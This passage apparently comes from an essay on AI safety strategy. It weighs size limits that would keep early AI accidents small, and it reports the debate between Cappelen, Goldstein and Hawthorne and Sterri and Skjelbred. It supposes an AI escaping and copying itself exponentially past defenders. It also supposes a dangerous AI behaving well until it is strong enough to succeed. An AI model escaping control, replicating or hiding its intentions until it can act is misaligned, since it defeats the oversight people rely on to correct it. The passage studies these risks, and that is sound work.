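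This assumes that defenders notice the escape at once. If they notice only when there are 50,000 copies, they have about four doublings left however many copies there were at the start, so starting with fewer gives them no extra time. A size limit therefore needs monitoring that can detect a small outbreak.

The early failure also has to teach people something. Cappelen and colleagues reply that institutions may learn from failure too slowly to keep up with AI. They also suggest that a climber who has a minor fall may not learn much from it. A limit could therefore make failures so mild that nobody changes course.

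In later work, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne proposed using AI accidents to build support for a ban on more advanced AI. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, object that it is probably wrong to make serious accidents more likely for an uncertain benefit. They add that companies might dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, while a very large one might come too late. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they propose responding to accidents, not causing them. A size limit is less ethically problematic because it is meant to make accidents smaller.

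Sterri and Skjelbred's most serious objection also applies to size limits. A dangerous AI might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed, so there might be no early failure. The defence assumes that weak systems fail in some of the same ways as strong ones. If a weak system behaves well only because it has nothing to gain yet by behaving badly, years of experience with it could leave people no better prepared for its successor.
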